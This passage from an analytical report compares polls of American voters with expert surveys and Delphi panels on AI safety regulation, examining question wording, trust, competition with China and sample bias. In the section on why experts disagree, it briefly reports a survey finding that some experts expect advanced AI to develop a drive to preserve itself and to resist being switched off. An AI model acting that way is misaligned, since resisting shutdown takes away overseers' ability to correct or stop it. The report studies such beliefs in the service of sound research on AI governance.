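The 78% to 8% result is the most lopsided, but it comes from the easiest test. Few people want no regulation at all, and the question described that option as leaving users responsible for all illegal activity, while it described the standards option as stopping AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of this question contains no argument against regulation.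 The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports a similar result, 81% to 6%, for a choice between guardrails and no regulation in states with competitive Senate races. This shows that the result is stable, but the alternative was again one that few people want.

Milder alternatives drew between 19% and 24% support. They are closer to the options that American politicians face. Claims Journal reports that in late September 2026, President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to police themselves through voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments. The most relevant results are therefore that voters preferred required to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. Support was weaker among voters aged 18 to 34, only half of whom preferred required review.

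The institute had asked people to choose between a ban and no regulation once before, in January 2025. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation. By June 2026, support for the ban had risen by 15 points, while support for no regulation had hardly changed. The share who were unsure fell by a similar amount, from about a third to a fifth. Support for the ban rose from 47% to 73% among Democrats but only from 48% to 56% among Republicans, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

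Trump took office during the January poll, and Democrats may since have turned against "no regulation" because it came to sound like his policy. The earlier poll covered Americans in general and the later one likely voters, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 26-point change within one party. A forced choice is harder than a simple support question, but politics still affects the answers.

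### How the alternative changes the answer

The June poll also asked voters whether to ban new data centres in their community, and support for the ban depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow data centres with AI safeguards, 38% chose the identically worded ban and 47% chose to allow them.

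The fall was 19 points among Democrats, 20 among Republicans and 18 among independents, so it didn't come from one party's dislike of unregulated business. The safeguards covered the safety, security and transparency of AI systems, along with help for workers who lose their jobs, none of which would make a data centre quieter or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Some voters were probably using a question about a local building to express a view about AI in general. Others may have liked the help for workers. Because the safeguards came as a package, the poll can't show which of them changed people's minds.

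When pollsters ask only about a ban, respondents have to imagine the alternative, and they may imagine different ones. This could affect the Quinnipiac University Poll's result on local data centres, since some people who opposed a data centre might accept one that came with rules.

Support for testing before release also seems to depend on the alternative. In the institute's poll, respondents preferred formal review to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%, but the light-touch option had the government step in "mainly after problems occur", which sounds like waiting for an accident. Fathom offered a more appealing alternative when it asked about child safety: people chose between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster deployment with ongoing monitoring. It describes the public as split on this question, even though 90% of its respondents had rated children's safety as very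 important, more than for any other principle, so people can care about a danger and still disagree about whether companies must deal with it before release.

### Hearing both sides

Researchers use deliberative surveys to estimate what people would think if they knew more. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, for example, briefs respondents on a policy proposal and has them rate arguments for and against it before they decide. This takes longer than an ordinary poll, but it gives people who have never heard of a measure something to base their answer on.

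The AI Policy Institute's questions with arguments on both sides are a much shorter version of the same idea, usually giving one sentence for each side. They can't show how many people the arguments persuaded, because the institute neither asked the same people before and after they read the arguments nor left the arguments out for a randomly chosen half of the sample.

The choice of arguments is a bigger limitation. In all four of the survey's support-or-oppose questions about testing, critics argued that testing would slow companies down, create bureaucracy or give the government too much power. Voters never read that a test might fail to detect a dangerous ability, or that a model could pass and still cause harm. These objections about effectiveness are the most relevant to a comparison with experts. The 71% who supported required tests after reading both sides had therefore weighed testing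 against delay, bureaucracy and government power, without being prompted to consider whether it would work.

### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

A forced choice compares whole packages, so it can't show which part of a package people care about. A conjoint experiment can, because it varies each part at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It worked as follows:

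1. Participants read a short introduction to one use of AI (in the workplace, policing or warfare) that described its benefits and risks at similar length.
2. They saw two proposals for regulating that use. Each proposal had a purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international).
3. A computer chose these features at random from the eight possible combinations, and never showed two identical proposals together.
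4. Participants chose the proposal they preferred and rated each one from 1 to 7.
5. They judged three pairs for each use of AI, or nine pairs in total, which gave the researchers 256,302 judgements of proposals.

The main result for each feature is its marginal mean, the share of proposals with that feature that participants chose, averaged over everything else in the proposals:

MM = E[Y | X = l]

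Here Y is 1 if the participant chose the proposal and 0 if not, and X = l means the proposal had the feature in question. Participants chose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. Because the computer assigned features at random, safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from a government or to be international. Any difference between their marginal means must therefore be due to their purpose.

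People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, with marginal means of about 56% and 44%. This understates how often they preferred safety when the two were paired, because in three out of every seven pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In the other four, the gap must have been about 12 × 7/4 = 21 points, or roughly 60% to 40%.

That is still far below the 81% of Americans who put safety before innovation in Quinnipiac's poll. One reason is that the participants were also weighing two other features. Another is that the average includes countries where the preference for safety was weak. Careless answers seem to have mattered less, since excluding the roughly 39% of participants who failed a demanding attention check made the preferences only slightly stronger. The introductions may also have reduced the gap by reminding people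 what they could gain from AI.

The other two features mattered much less. Participants preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies, and international rules to national ones, by only about 3 points each. The preference for governments also depended on question order. Compared with the first topic people saw, it was about 4 points stronger in the second and about 3 points stronger in the third. Given the 3-point average, this implies that it was close to zero in the first. In the workplace questions, participants had no clear preference between governments and companies.

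Americans, like Britons and Germans, had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Americans also preferred rules written by government to rules written by companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese participants had the strongest preference for government-written rules and favoured national over international ones. Their preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), although it was significant in the unweighted analysis.

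Left-right ideology made no difference to people's preferences, but those who saw AI as risky favoured safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared participants who had high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This elite group cared less about safety relative to innovation and preferred government authority more strongly. Few of them are likely to be AI specialists, but specialists tend to be well educated and well paid. Some of the gap between experts and the public could therefore reflect social position rather than knowledge of AI.

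The experiment tests broad principles rather than particular measures. None of the proposals mentioned an off switch, a safety test or a limit on chip exports. Someone could consistently choose "people's safety against AI harms" and still oppose all three measures, because they thought the measures were useless or had a different harm in mind. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so participants were mostly choosing between proposals they were willing to accept.

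### Whom people trust to run advanced AI

Support for oversight is also less firm when people have to say who should be in charge. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) analysed answers from 2,000 US adults in the American Life Panel, a standing survey panel run by the research organisation RAND. In spring 2025, 78% of them rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10.

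Respondents were then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a specific arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

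Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion. It could also mean that they distrusted everyone on the list, which would be a bigger obstacle for any new regulator. The question is also weak because it allowed only one answer, even though a person might want a company to operate an AI system and a government agency to oversee it.

In a statistical model that held age, sex, income and other attitudes constant, each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring went with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI went with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government and 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, but with no clear difference in the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Someone five points more concerned about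 Chinese leadership would therefore have about twice the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above".

Other surveys suggest that Americans trust experts more than politicians. In Fathom's poll, 71% trusted independent experts on AI governance, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. The figure for companies seems surprisingly high given Quinnipiac's finding that only 24% trust the leaders of AI companies. People may trust a company's technical knowledge but distrust its executives' motives, or they may think of different companies when asked about "tech" instead of "AI". In either case, support for a law that leaves testing to companies could depend on whether its advocates talk about firms or the people who run them.

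### Safety and staying ahead of China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would help China overtake the United States. Many Americans want both safety and a US lead in AI. Claims Journal reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69% considered it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half must have given both answers. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries and 80% wanted to keep safety rules, so at least 59% must have held both views.

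Asking people how important each goal is gives a first idea of which matters more to them. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said that competing with China was extremely or very important, compared with the 8 in 10 who said so of human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gives a similar figure, 43%, for the importance of American leadership.

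Other surveys report much more enthusiasm for American leadership in AI, mostly because they count milder support. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* counts everyone who rated it at 6 or more out of 10, and gets 72%. Pew's total rises to 77% if it includes people who called American leadership "somewhat" important. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but for many of them it is not a high priority.

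Importance ratings still don't require respondents to give anything up. Several polls did ask people to choose, or at least to accept a risk. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes results from a Politico poll. The table compares these with polls by the AI Policy Institute, Fathom and Fox News (the last as reported by Balara).

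| Poll | The cautious option | What it put at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for caution, 2 in 10 for speed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More safety review before release | Quick development by American companies | 69% for review, 19% against |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possibly the lead in AI | Majority for stricter rules |
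| Fathom, spring 2026 | International coordination on AGI | Full American control over its own AI | 49% for coordination, 41% for control |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk to humanity | Possibly falling behind | Split |

Public support for domestic AI rules holds up better than support for slowing development or sharing control with other countries. The clearest evidence comes from Fathom's questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Slowing AGI development until people understood the risks better had 83% support. Opinion divided almost evenly when the question added that countries would coordinate the slowdown, and support fell further when it said that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions.

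The Change Research and Politico results are harder to reconcile, because both polls warned people that the United States might fall behind. The results may differ because the polls described different policies. "Stricter rules" could include rules that barely delay AI development, whereas "slowing down" implies a certain delay. The debate had also changed between April and September. By September, Ortutay and Sanders report, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was resisting one because of China, so his supporters had a clearer cue about which answer matched his position.

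Respondents can also reject the premise of the question. Someone who doubts that safety rules would help China can choose the rules without giving anything up, and their answer looks the same as that of someone who would accept second place. The phrase "staying ahead" similarly assumes a US lead. In the survey by Pew Research Center, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and the rest mostly saw no difference or weren't sure. People who believe China already leads may think there is no lead to protect, or may be all the more anxious to catch up.

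Concern about China can also be a reason to regulate. When the AI Policy Institute asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, and 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. Export controls and cybersecurity requirements both restrict companies to protect that advantage. Concern about China mainly weakens support for measures that would slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones.

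Warning that China might take the lead also weakens support more among Republicans. Pew found that 54% of Republicans considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. In Fathom's survey, Republicans were the only group to prefer national control to international coordination on AGI. Even with the warning about China, Swartz reports that more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them.

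## Expert panels on which measures would work and could be adopted

Pollsters seldom ask voters whether an AI safety measure would work or whether a government could pass it. Researchers have asked specialists both questions, and two of their studies seem to contradict each other on audits. In a 2024 survey, 76 experts rated 27 ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, and between 62% and 87% considered third-party audits effective, depending on the risk. A few months later, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 American specialists about eleven categories of law and policy, and mandatory audits ranked among the least promising.

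The two groups probably disagree much less than these results suggest, because the researchers gave them different assumptions to work from and used "feasible" in different senses.

### How a Delphi study works

The RAND study used the Delphi method. In each round, experts fill in a questionnaire alone and give reasons for their answers. The researchers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their ratings in the next round. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and people who misread a question can correct their answer once they see how others understood it.

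*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study of 272 experts, had three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. In the first, experts rated the AI risks they knew about and could explain their ratings. In the second, they saw charts of the panel's answers, read one another's comments, and could revise their own earlier answers, which were already filled in. The third round repeated this with the second round's results. Filling in the earlier answers saved the experts time but also made it easy to leave those answers unchanged, so an unchanged rating isn't strong evidence that an expert was sure of it.

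Researchers also have to decide what counts as agreement. For some of their questions, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Ojanen and colleagues, who ran the European study, used a looser rule and called consensus "high" if 80% of answers fell in two neighbouring categories. By that rule, their panel had a high consensus that severe safety restrictions on larger AI models were "neutral to unlikely", although half of the people in that consensus had chosen the neutral answer.

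The European study was a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that maps the options and the reasons for disagreement instead of seeking consensus. It had 22 participants in the first round and 19 in the second, but only 12 people took part in both. Second-round participants answered new questions and received only general findings from the first round. The study is therefore closer to two related surveys than to a panel revising its opinions, and its results can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

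Dropouts are a problem for any Delphi study. In the MIT study, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. RAND's panel began with 24 members, but ThinkTankWeekly, a website that condenses think-tank research, gives the number as 16 in its summary of the report by Romanosky and colleagues. If 16 is the number who finished, a third of the panel dropped out.

Dropout may explain why RAND's panel had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories by the end. If eight people who rated a measure 3.6 out of 5 dropped out and sixteen who rated it 2.7 stayed, the average would fall from 3.0 to 2.7 without anyone changing their mind. Political events could also have lowered the ratings. The study ran from January to February 2025, and Donald Trump took office partway through and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day. The panel may also have found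 the sceptics' arguments persuasive, which is how a Delphi study is supposed to work.

### One measure under two sets of assumptions

| | Survey of 76 experts | Romanosky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they rated | 27 specific measures | 11 categories of law and policy |
| Adoption | Assumed: the law requires the measure and it is well run | Part of what the panel had to judge |
| Meaning of "feasible" | Science and engineering allow it | It is practical and could happen in American politics |
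| Harms considered | Systemic risks, from discrimination to biological weapons | Catastrophes such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control |
| Result for audits | 62% to 87% call them effective | Among the least promising |

The difference in assumptions is enough to reverse a ranking. The expected benefit of a measure has three parts:

expected reduction in risk = P(adopted) × P(followed if adopted) × reduction in risk if followed

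The 76 experts judged only the last part, because the researchers told them to assume the first two. RAND's specialists had to consider all three. As an invented example, suppose an expert believes that a mandatory audit would cut a risk by 40% if developers complied, but has only a 10% chance of becoming law and, if it does, a 70% chance of being properly enforced. The expected risk reduction is 2.8%. The same expert believes that a voluntary standard would cut the risk by only 10%, but has an 80% chance of being agreed and then a 50% chance of being followed, so the expected reduction is 4%. This expert could, without contradiction, rate audits as four times as effective as voluntary standards in the first study and as less promising in the second.

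The two feasibility results are also compatible. Engineers may know how to give an outside auditor access to a model even if Congress has no intention of requiring it. RAND's panel considered comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years, and the 2024 survey excluded that question by design.

Some disagreement probably remains after allowing for all this. According to RAND's own summary, the panel found both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories uncertain. ThinkTankWeekly reports that the experts considered nearly all the categories desirable and doubted only their feasibility. The two studies would then hardly conflict, but RAND's account of its own results deserves more weight. Specialists can have doubts about a mandatory audit for non-political reasons, for instance because they think the methods are too immature to write into law.

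RAND's panel also seems to have doubted that laws would influence everyone who could cause a catastrophe. ThinkTankWeekly gives average effectiveness ratings of 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users, presumably on a five-point scale. An audit requirement can bind a company, but it does little to restrain someone who has downloaded an open-weight model to misuse it. The 2024 survey's assumption that each measure was well run understates this problem.

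Running a measure well can also be harder than passing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which the federal office that tests AI models would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The office could not block a release, and if it missed the evaluation deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore work only if the office had enough staff and tools to evaluate every new model on time. Concessions like these may make a bill easier to pass, but they also make it less like the well-run measure the 76 experts had in mind.

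### Why voluntary measures came first

RAND's panel gave its highest rankings to voluntary safety standards and to incentives for finding and disclosing risks. These incentives include bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Romanosky and colleagues recommend concentrating on measures of this kind, which companies, non-profits and state governments can introduce without federal help.

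Experts who rank voluntary standards first may still prefer a law. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how good practice often becomes compulsory: companies experiment, the best methods spread, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn the standards into law. Someone who wants mandatory audits in 2035 could reasonably support voluntary ones now. The risk is that companies get used to a voluntary system and then use it as an argument against a law.

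RAND's panel also considered the states a more promising route than Congress. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about one in eight, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills covered topics as varied as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily a state could pass a law on catastrophic risks. A federal law that bars states from making their own AI rules could also close this route.

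### What experts want and what they expect

Experts agree most when researchers ask only what should happen. In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. A majority supported 49 of them, and 98% supported third-party audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and risk assessments before release. The specialists disagreed with a practice in only 4.5% of their 2,285 ratings. Company staff were the most supportive group, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics.

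These answers are now mainly of historical interest. They date from a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and the experts were saying what companies should do, not what the law should require or what was feasible. But the answers still show that experts, like the public, approve of nearly every safeguard when asked about each one separately. Practices that involved notifying others were less popular. Notifying a government before releasing a model averaged 0.9, and notifying other AI companies averaged 0.4, the lowest score.

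Most members of the European panel wanted global governance but few expected it, and the panel's hopes and expectations differed on other questions too. Eighteen of the 22 respondents expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and none of them considered this desirable. The panel also wanted more citizen participation than it expected.

The European experts were more divided on restricting larger models. Ten of 21 respondents wanted governments to severely restrict the development and release of ever more capable models on safety grounds, and five opposed this. At most three of 22 thought governments were likely to do so.

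Ojanen and colleagues' European panel considered voluntary measures more probable than binding ones, which matches RAND's result. But the panel strongly opposed continued reliance on self-regulation. One respondent cited Britain, where AI companies had promised early access to their models for testing but, according to the respondent, had not provided it. Together, the two studies suggest that experts often rate voluntary measures highly because they expect nothing stronger to be adopted.

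The European experts also cared more about enforcement than about the wording of the law. When they rated six ways to keep the EU's AI Act effective as the technology changes, 84% said adequate resources for the enforcing authorities were important, more than for any other option. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision before complying fully with the law.

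### How much realistic measures would help

Saeri and colleagues asked more broadly how much safer the world would be if governments and companies made a reasonable effort. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios for the next five years. In "business as usual", nobody added AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

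| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

For these risks, experts expected a reasonable effort to remove between two fifths and three fifths of the danger. "Misalignment" means AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend, and "competitive dynamics" means companies or countries releasing unsafe systems because they are in a race. The number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 of 24 to five, but none fell below 5%.

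The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights and democracy on a similar scale. Treating the first two as equivalent puts the value of a life at $100,000, which is very low, so the financial threshold was much easier to reach than the human one. An expert who expected an expensive cyberattack and one who expected a pandemic could have given the same answer. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows them to differ by almost a factor of ten.

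The relative reductions may be more reliable, since each expert applied the same definition of catastrophe to both scenarios. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined mandatory audits while another imagined better staff training. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't ask which measures would work. Their results don't show whether audits are better than voluntary standards, but they suggest that most experts see moderate action as worthwhile though insufficient.

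The MIT team nevertheless concludes from the study that voluntary action by developers is not enough, though the panel did not vote on this. The panel gave governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for reducing the risks. The team adds that a developer who slows down to make its models safer bears the burden alone while everyone else shares the benefit, so competition discourages caution unless rules apply to all. RAND's panel could accept this reasoning and still rate mandatory rules as unpromising, because it was also judging whether they would ever be adopted.

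### Why experts disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks, and that operators could switch off a misbehaving system. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

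This division affects how experts judge a kill switch. Overall, 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, industry staff 2.71 and safety researchers 1.29. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. An expert in the first cluster might consider a law on off switches unnecessary, believing that the switch already exists, while an expert in the second might badly want such a law but doubt that it would work against a capable system that resisted.

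The figure for safety researchers comes from at most ten people, about 9% of the sample. All nine of their published averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. An average of 1.29 from seven people means that none of them agreed. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field belonged to, so they may have learned similar arguments from the same teachers.

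Field suggests that many experts are unconcerned because they don't know the basic ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% of participants knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. But their views could instead explain their familiarity, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and those who find the theory unconvincing may stop reading early. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

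The two camps also overlap. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated in public debate and still deserve attention from the people who build the systems.

Experts also disagree about which risks matter most. When the European panel picked up to three AI risks to democratic societies, 12 of 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies and only five chose the safety and security of advanced systems. Someone in the first group could consider a safety test sound and still give it a low priority because it would leave the same companies in charge. Large AI companies may even be able to afford testing more easily than their smaller rivals. The MIT panel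 was also divided. Weapons and cyberattacks, the risk its experts named most often among their top three concerns, appeared on only 27% of their lists.

Better evidence would resolve only some of these disputes. Tests could show whether an audit detects a dangerous capability, and events will show whether Congress passes a law. But Saeri and colleagues point out that disagreement about who should be responsible for a risk is largely about values. Two experts could agree on every fact about a data centre and still disagree about whether its owner should be responsible for what a customer's AI system does.

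### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is unusual and carries some weight because the signatories work for the companies that such tools would slow down.

The letter is still a signed statement, so unlike a survey it doesn't count people who disagree. Its 1,100 signatures would represent 11% of the employees who could have signed if there were 10,000 of them, and about 2% if there were 50,000. Even an exact total wouldn't show what the others thought. Some may have opposed the request, while others may have agreed with it but worried about their jobs, disliked a phrase or never seen the letter. The signatories may also have agreed on little beyond the text. For example,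 some may want to be able to slow AI development in an emergency, while others may want to slow it now.

The letter therefore shows that at least 1,100 insiders cared enough about this request to sign. Finding out how common their view is would require an anonymous survey of a random sample of staff, with an option to disagree.

### Who is missing from the panels

| Study | Invited | Took part | Response rate |
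|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 92 | 51 | 55% |
| Saeri and colleagues, direct invitations and referrals | 826 | 163 | 20% |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 203 | 29 | 14% |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

The study by Schuett and colleagues had the best response rate, but its sample isn't necessarily the most representative. They chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and such people usually already think the subject matters. The 98% support for audits in this group is not a good estimate of support among machine-learning researchers in general.

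The MIT panel has a similar problem. Its other members came through an open nomination form and professional networks, and Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who put themselves forward may be more worried than their peers. Each expert also rated only the risks they specialised in, which are probably the ones that worry them most. The researchers note that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with a good track record do. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America.

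The effect of these biases on ratings of particular measures is less clear. A worried expert may be more willing to call audits desirable, but may also doubt that they are strong enough. Panels with few company employees could overrate rules that are hard to carry out, though company staff were the most enthusiastic group in the 2023 survey. Each member of RAND's small panel accounts for at least 4 percentage points, so the order of measures with similar ratings could depend on who happened to accept the invitation.

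Another weakness of the political feasibility judgements is that none of these studies checked how well its experts could predict what Congress will do, which is a different skill from understanding AI. RAND's panel included policy specialists, who at least follow policymaking professionally. A stronger study would add former legislators, congressional staff and experienced forecasters, and compare their predictions with what happened.

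### How well the feasibility ratings have aged

RAND collected its ratings early in 2025, and American politics has changed enough since then that a panel convened today would probably rate mandatory testing as more feasible. By June 2026, White House officials were considering a formal review of AI models before release, and federal proposals differed on whether the review should be mandatory. By September, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which RAND's panel might reasonably have expected the industry to resist.

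So far, though, events have mostly followed the order that RAND's panel predicted. The agreement that President Trump announced in September 2026 included third-party safety assessments, but it was voluntary. The panel's forecast covered five to ten years, so it can't be judged until the 2030s, although a serious accident could overturn it sooner. Governments often respond to disasters by passing laws they had previously rejected as impractical.

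In Europe, the AI Act has already passed, and the main question now is how it will be enforced. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not start until August 2026, and that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far companies must reduce the risks. Ojanen and colleagues add that the European Commission has since proposed simplifying the Act, which could remove some of the tools that regulators need to enforce it. The panel's emphasis on enforcement is therefore more useful now than a prediction about legislation would be.

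The ratings of technical feasibility may need updating too. The 76 experts gave them in 2024, when AI systems mostly answered questions and wrote short pieces of code. Many now work for hours without supervision, so tests have to cover what they might do over a long series of actions as well as what they say. An audit that was feasible for the models of 2024 may be much harder to carry out on those of 2026.

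## Surveys that question both the public and experts

Most comparisons between the public and experts set a poll against an expert panel, and the two usually differ in wording and date. A difference between their results then has four possible sources:

difference in results = difference in opinion + effect of wording + change over time + bias in who took part

Asking the public and experts the same question at about the same time largely removes the differences caused by wording and timing, which can both be large. A researcher who gave voters one version of the AI Policy Institute's question about banning data centres, and experts the other, could have found a 19-point gap even if the two groups had identical opinions. Timing can matter almost as much. Americans' concern about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months to August 2023.

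Even when a survey asks the public and experts the same questions, a source of error remains because the results depend on which experts take part. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts how AI would affect criminal justice by 2040, and 40% expected more harm than good while 25% expected more good than harm. Pew Research Center asked experts about the next 20 years, and they were evenly divided, with 32% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. The Elon centre did not ask the public its question, so its result can't show a gap between public and expert opinion.

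### Pew's paired surveys

Pew Research Center ran the largest of these comparisons in 2024, putting many of the same questions to 5,410 US adults from its random panel and 1,013 authors and speakers from AI conferences. It published the results in April 2025. In Pew's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, researcher Brian Kennedy explains that the team surveyed only experts living in the United States to make the two groups easier to compare.

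Most experts probably answered about two months after the public, but still before the presidential election. The public answered between August 12 and 18. Few experts replied to the first invitations that month, so Pew waited for the academic year to start, rewrote the invitations and added a $25 gift card. It sent the main batch on October 3 and closed the expert survey at the end of the month.

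| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| It will be negative | 35% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| The government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |
| The government will go too far | 21% | 28% |
| Not sure about regulation | 21% | 16% |
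| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The public and the experts differed by 39 percentage points on whether AI would be good for the country but by only 2 points on whether the government would regulate it too little. Optimism about a technology is evidently distinct from support for regulating it. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 56% worried about too little regulation, so at least 32% must have held both views.

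The agreement on regulation is slightly weaker than it looks. Chance could easily account for the 2-point difference, but it would explain only about 3 of the 7 points by which experts were more likely to fear too much regulation. Among people who had an opinion, 73% of the public and 67% of experts thought the government would not go far enough. (Readers who check these figures may find a discrepancy. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, the web version of Pew's chapter on the subject, give the two "not sure" figures the wrong way round.)

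Whether someone worries that the government will do too little depends on both how much regulation they want and how much they expect. A voter who wants strict rules and expects mild ones gives the same answer as an engineer who wants mild rules and expects none. Pew's result shows that majorities of both the public and experts expected less regulation than they wanted, but not that the two groups wanted the same amount.

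Neither group had much faith in the institutions that would have to carry out the rules. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that experts and the public share this distrust. The public's distrust of government was stronger, though. Pew found that 21% of adults had no confidence at all in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 9% of experts.

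These figures are now two years old, and the public has since become more pessimistic. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Americans are more worried that AI is moving too fast. The accompanying *Methodology* (Park, 2026) lists only Pew's panel of adults as the source of the data, and Pew does not seem to have surveyed experts again. If experts' views have stayed the same, the gap in optimism has grown, but two more years of AI progress may have changed their views too.

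### Voters and experts on 18 risks

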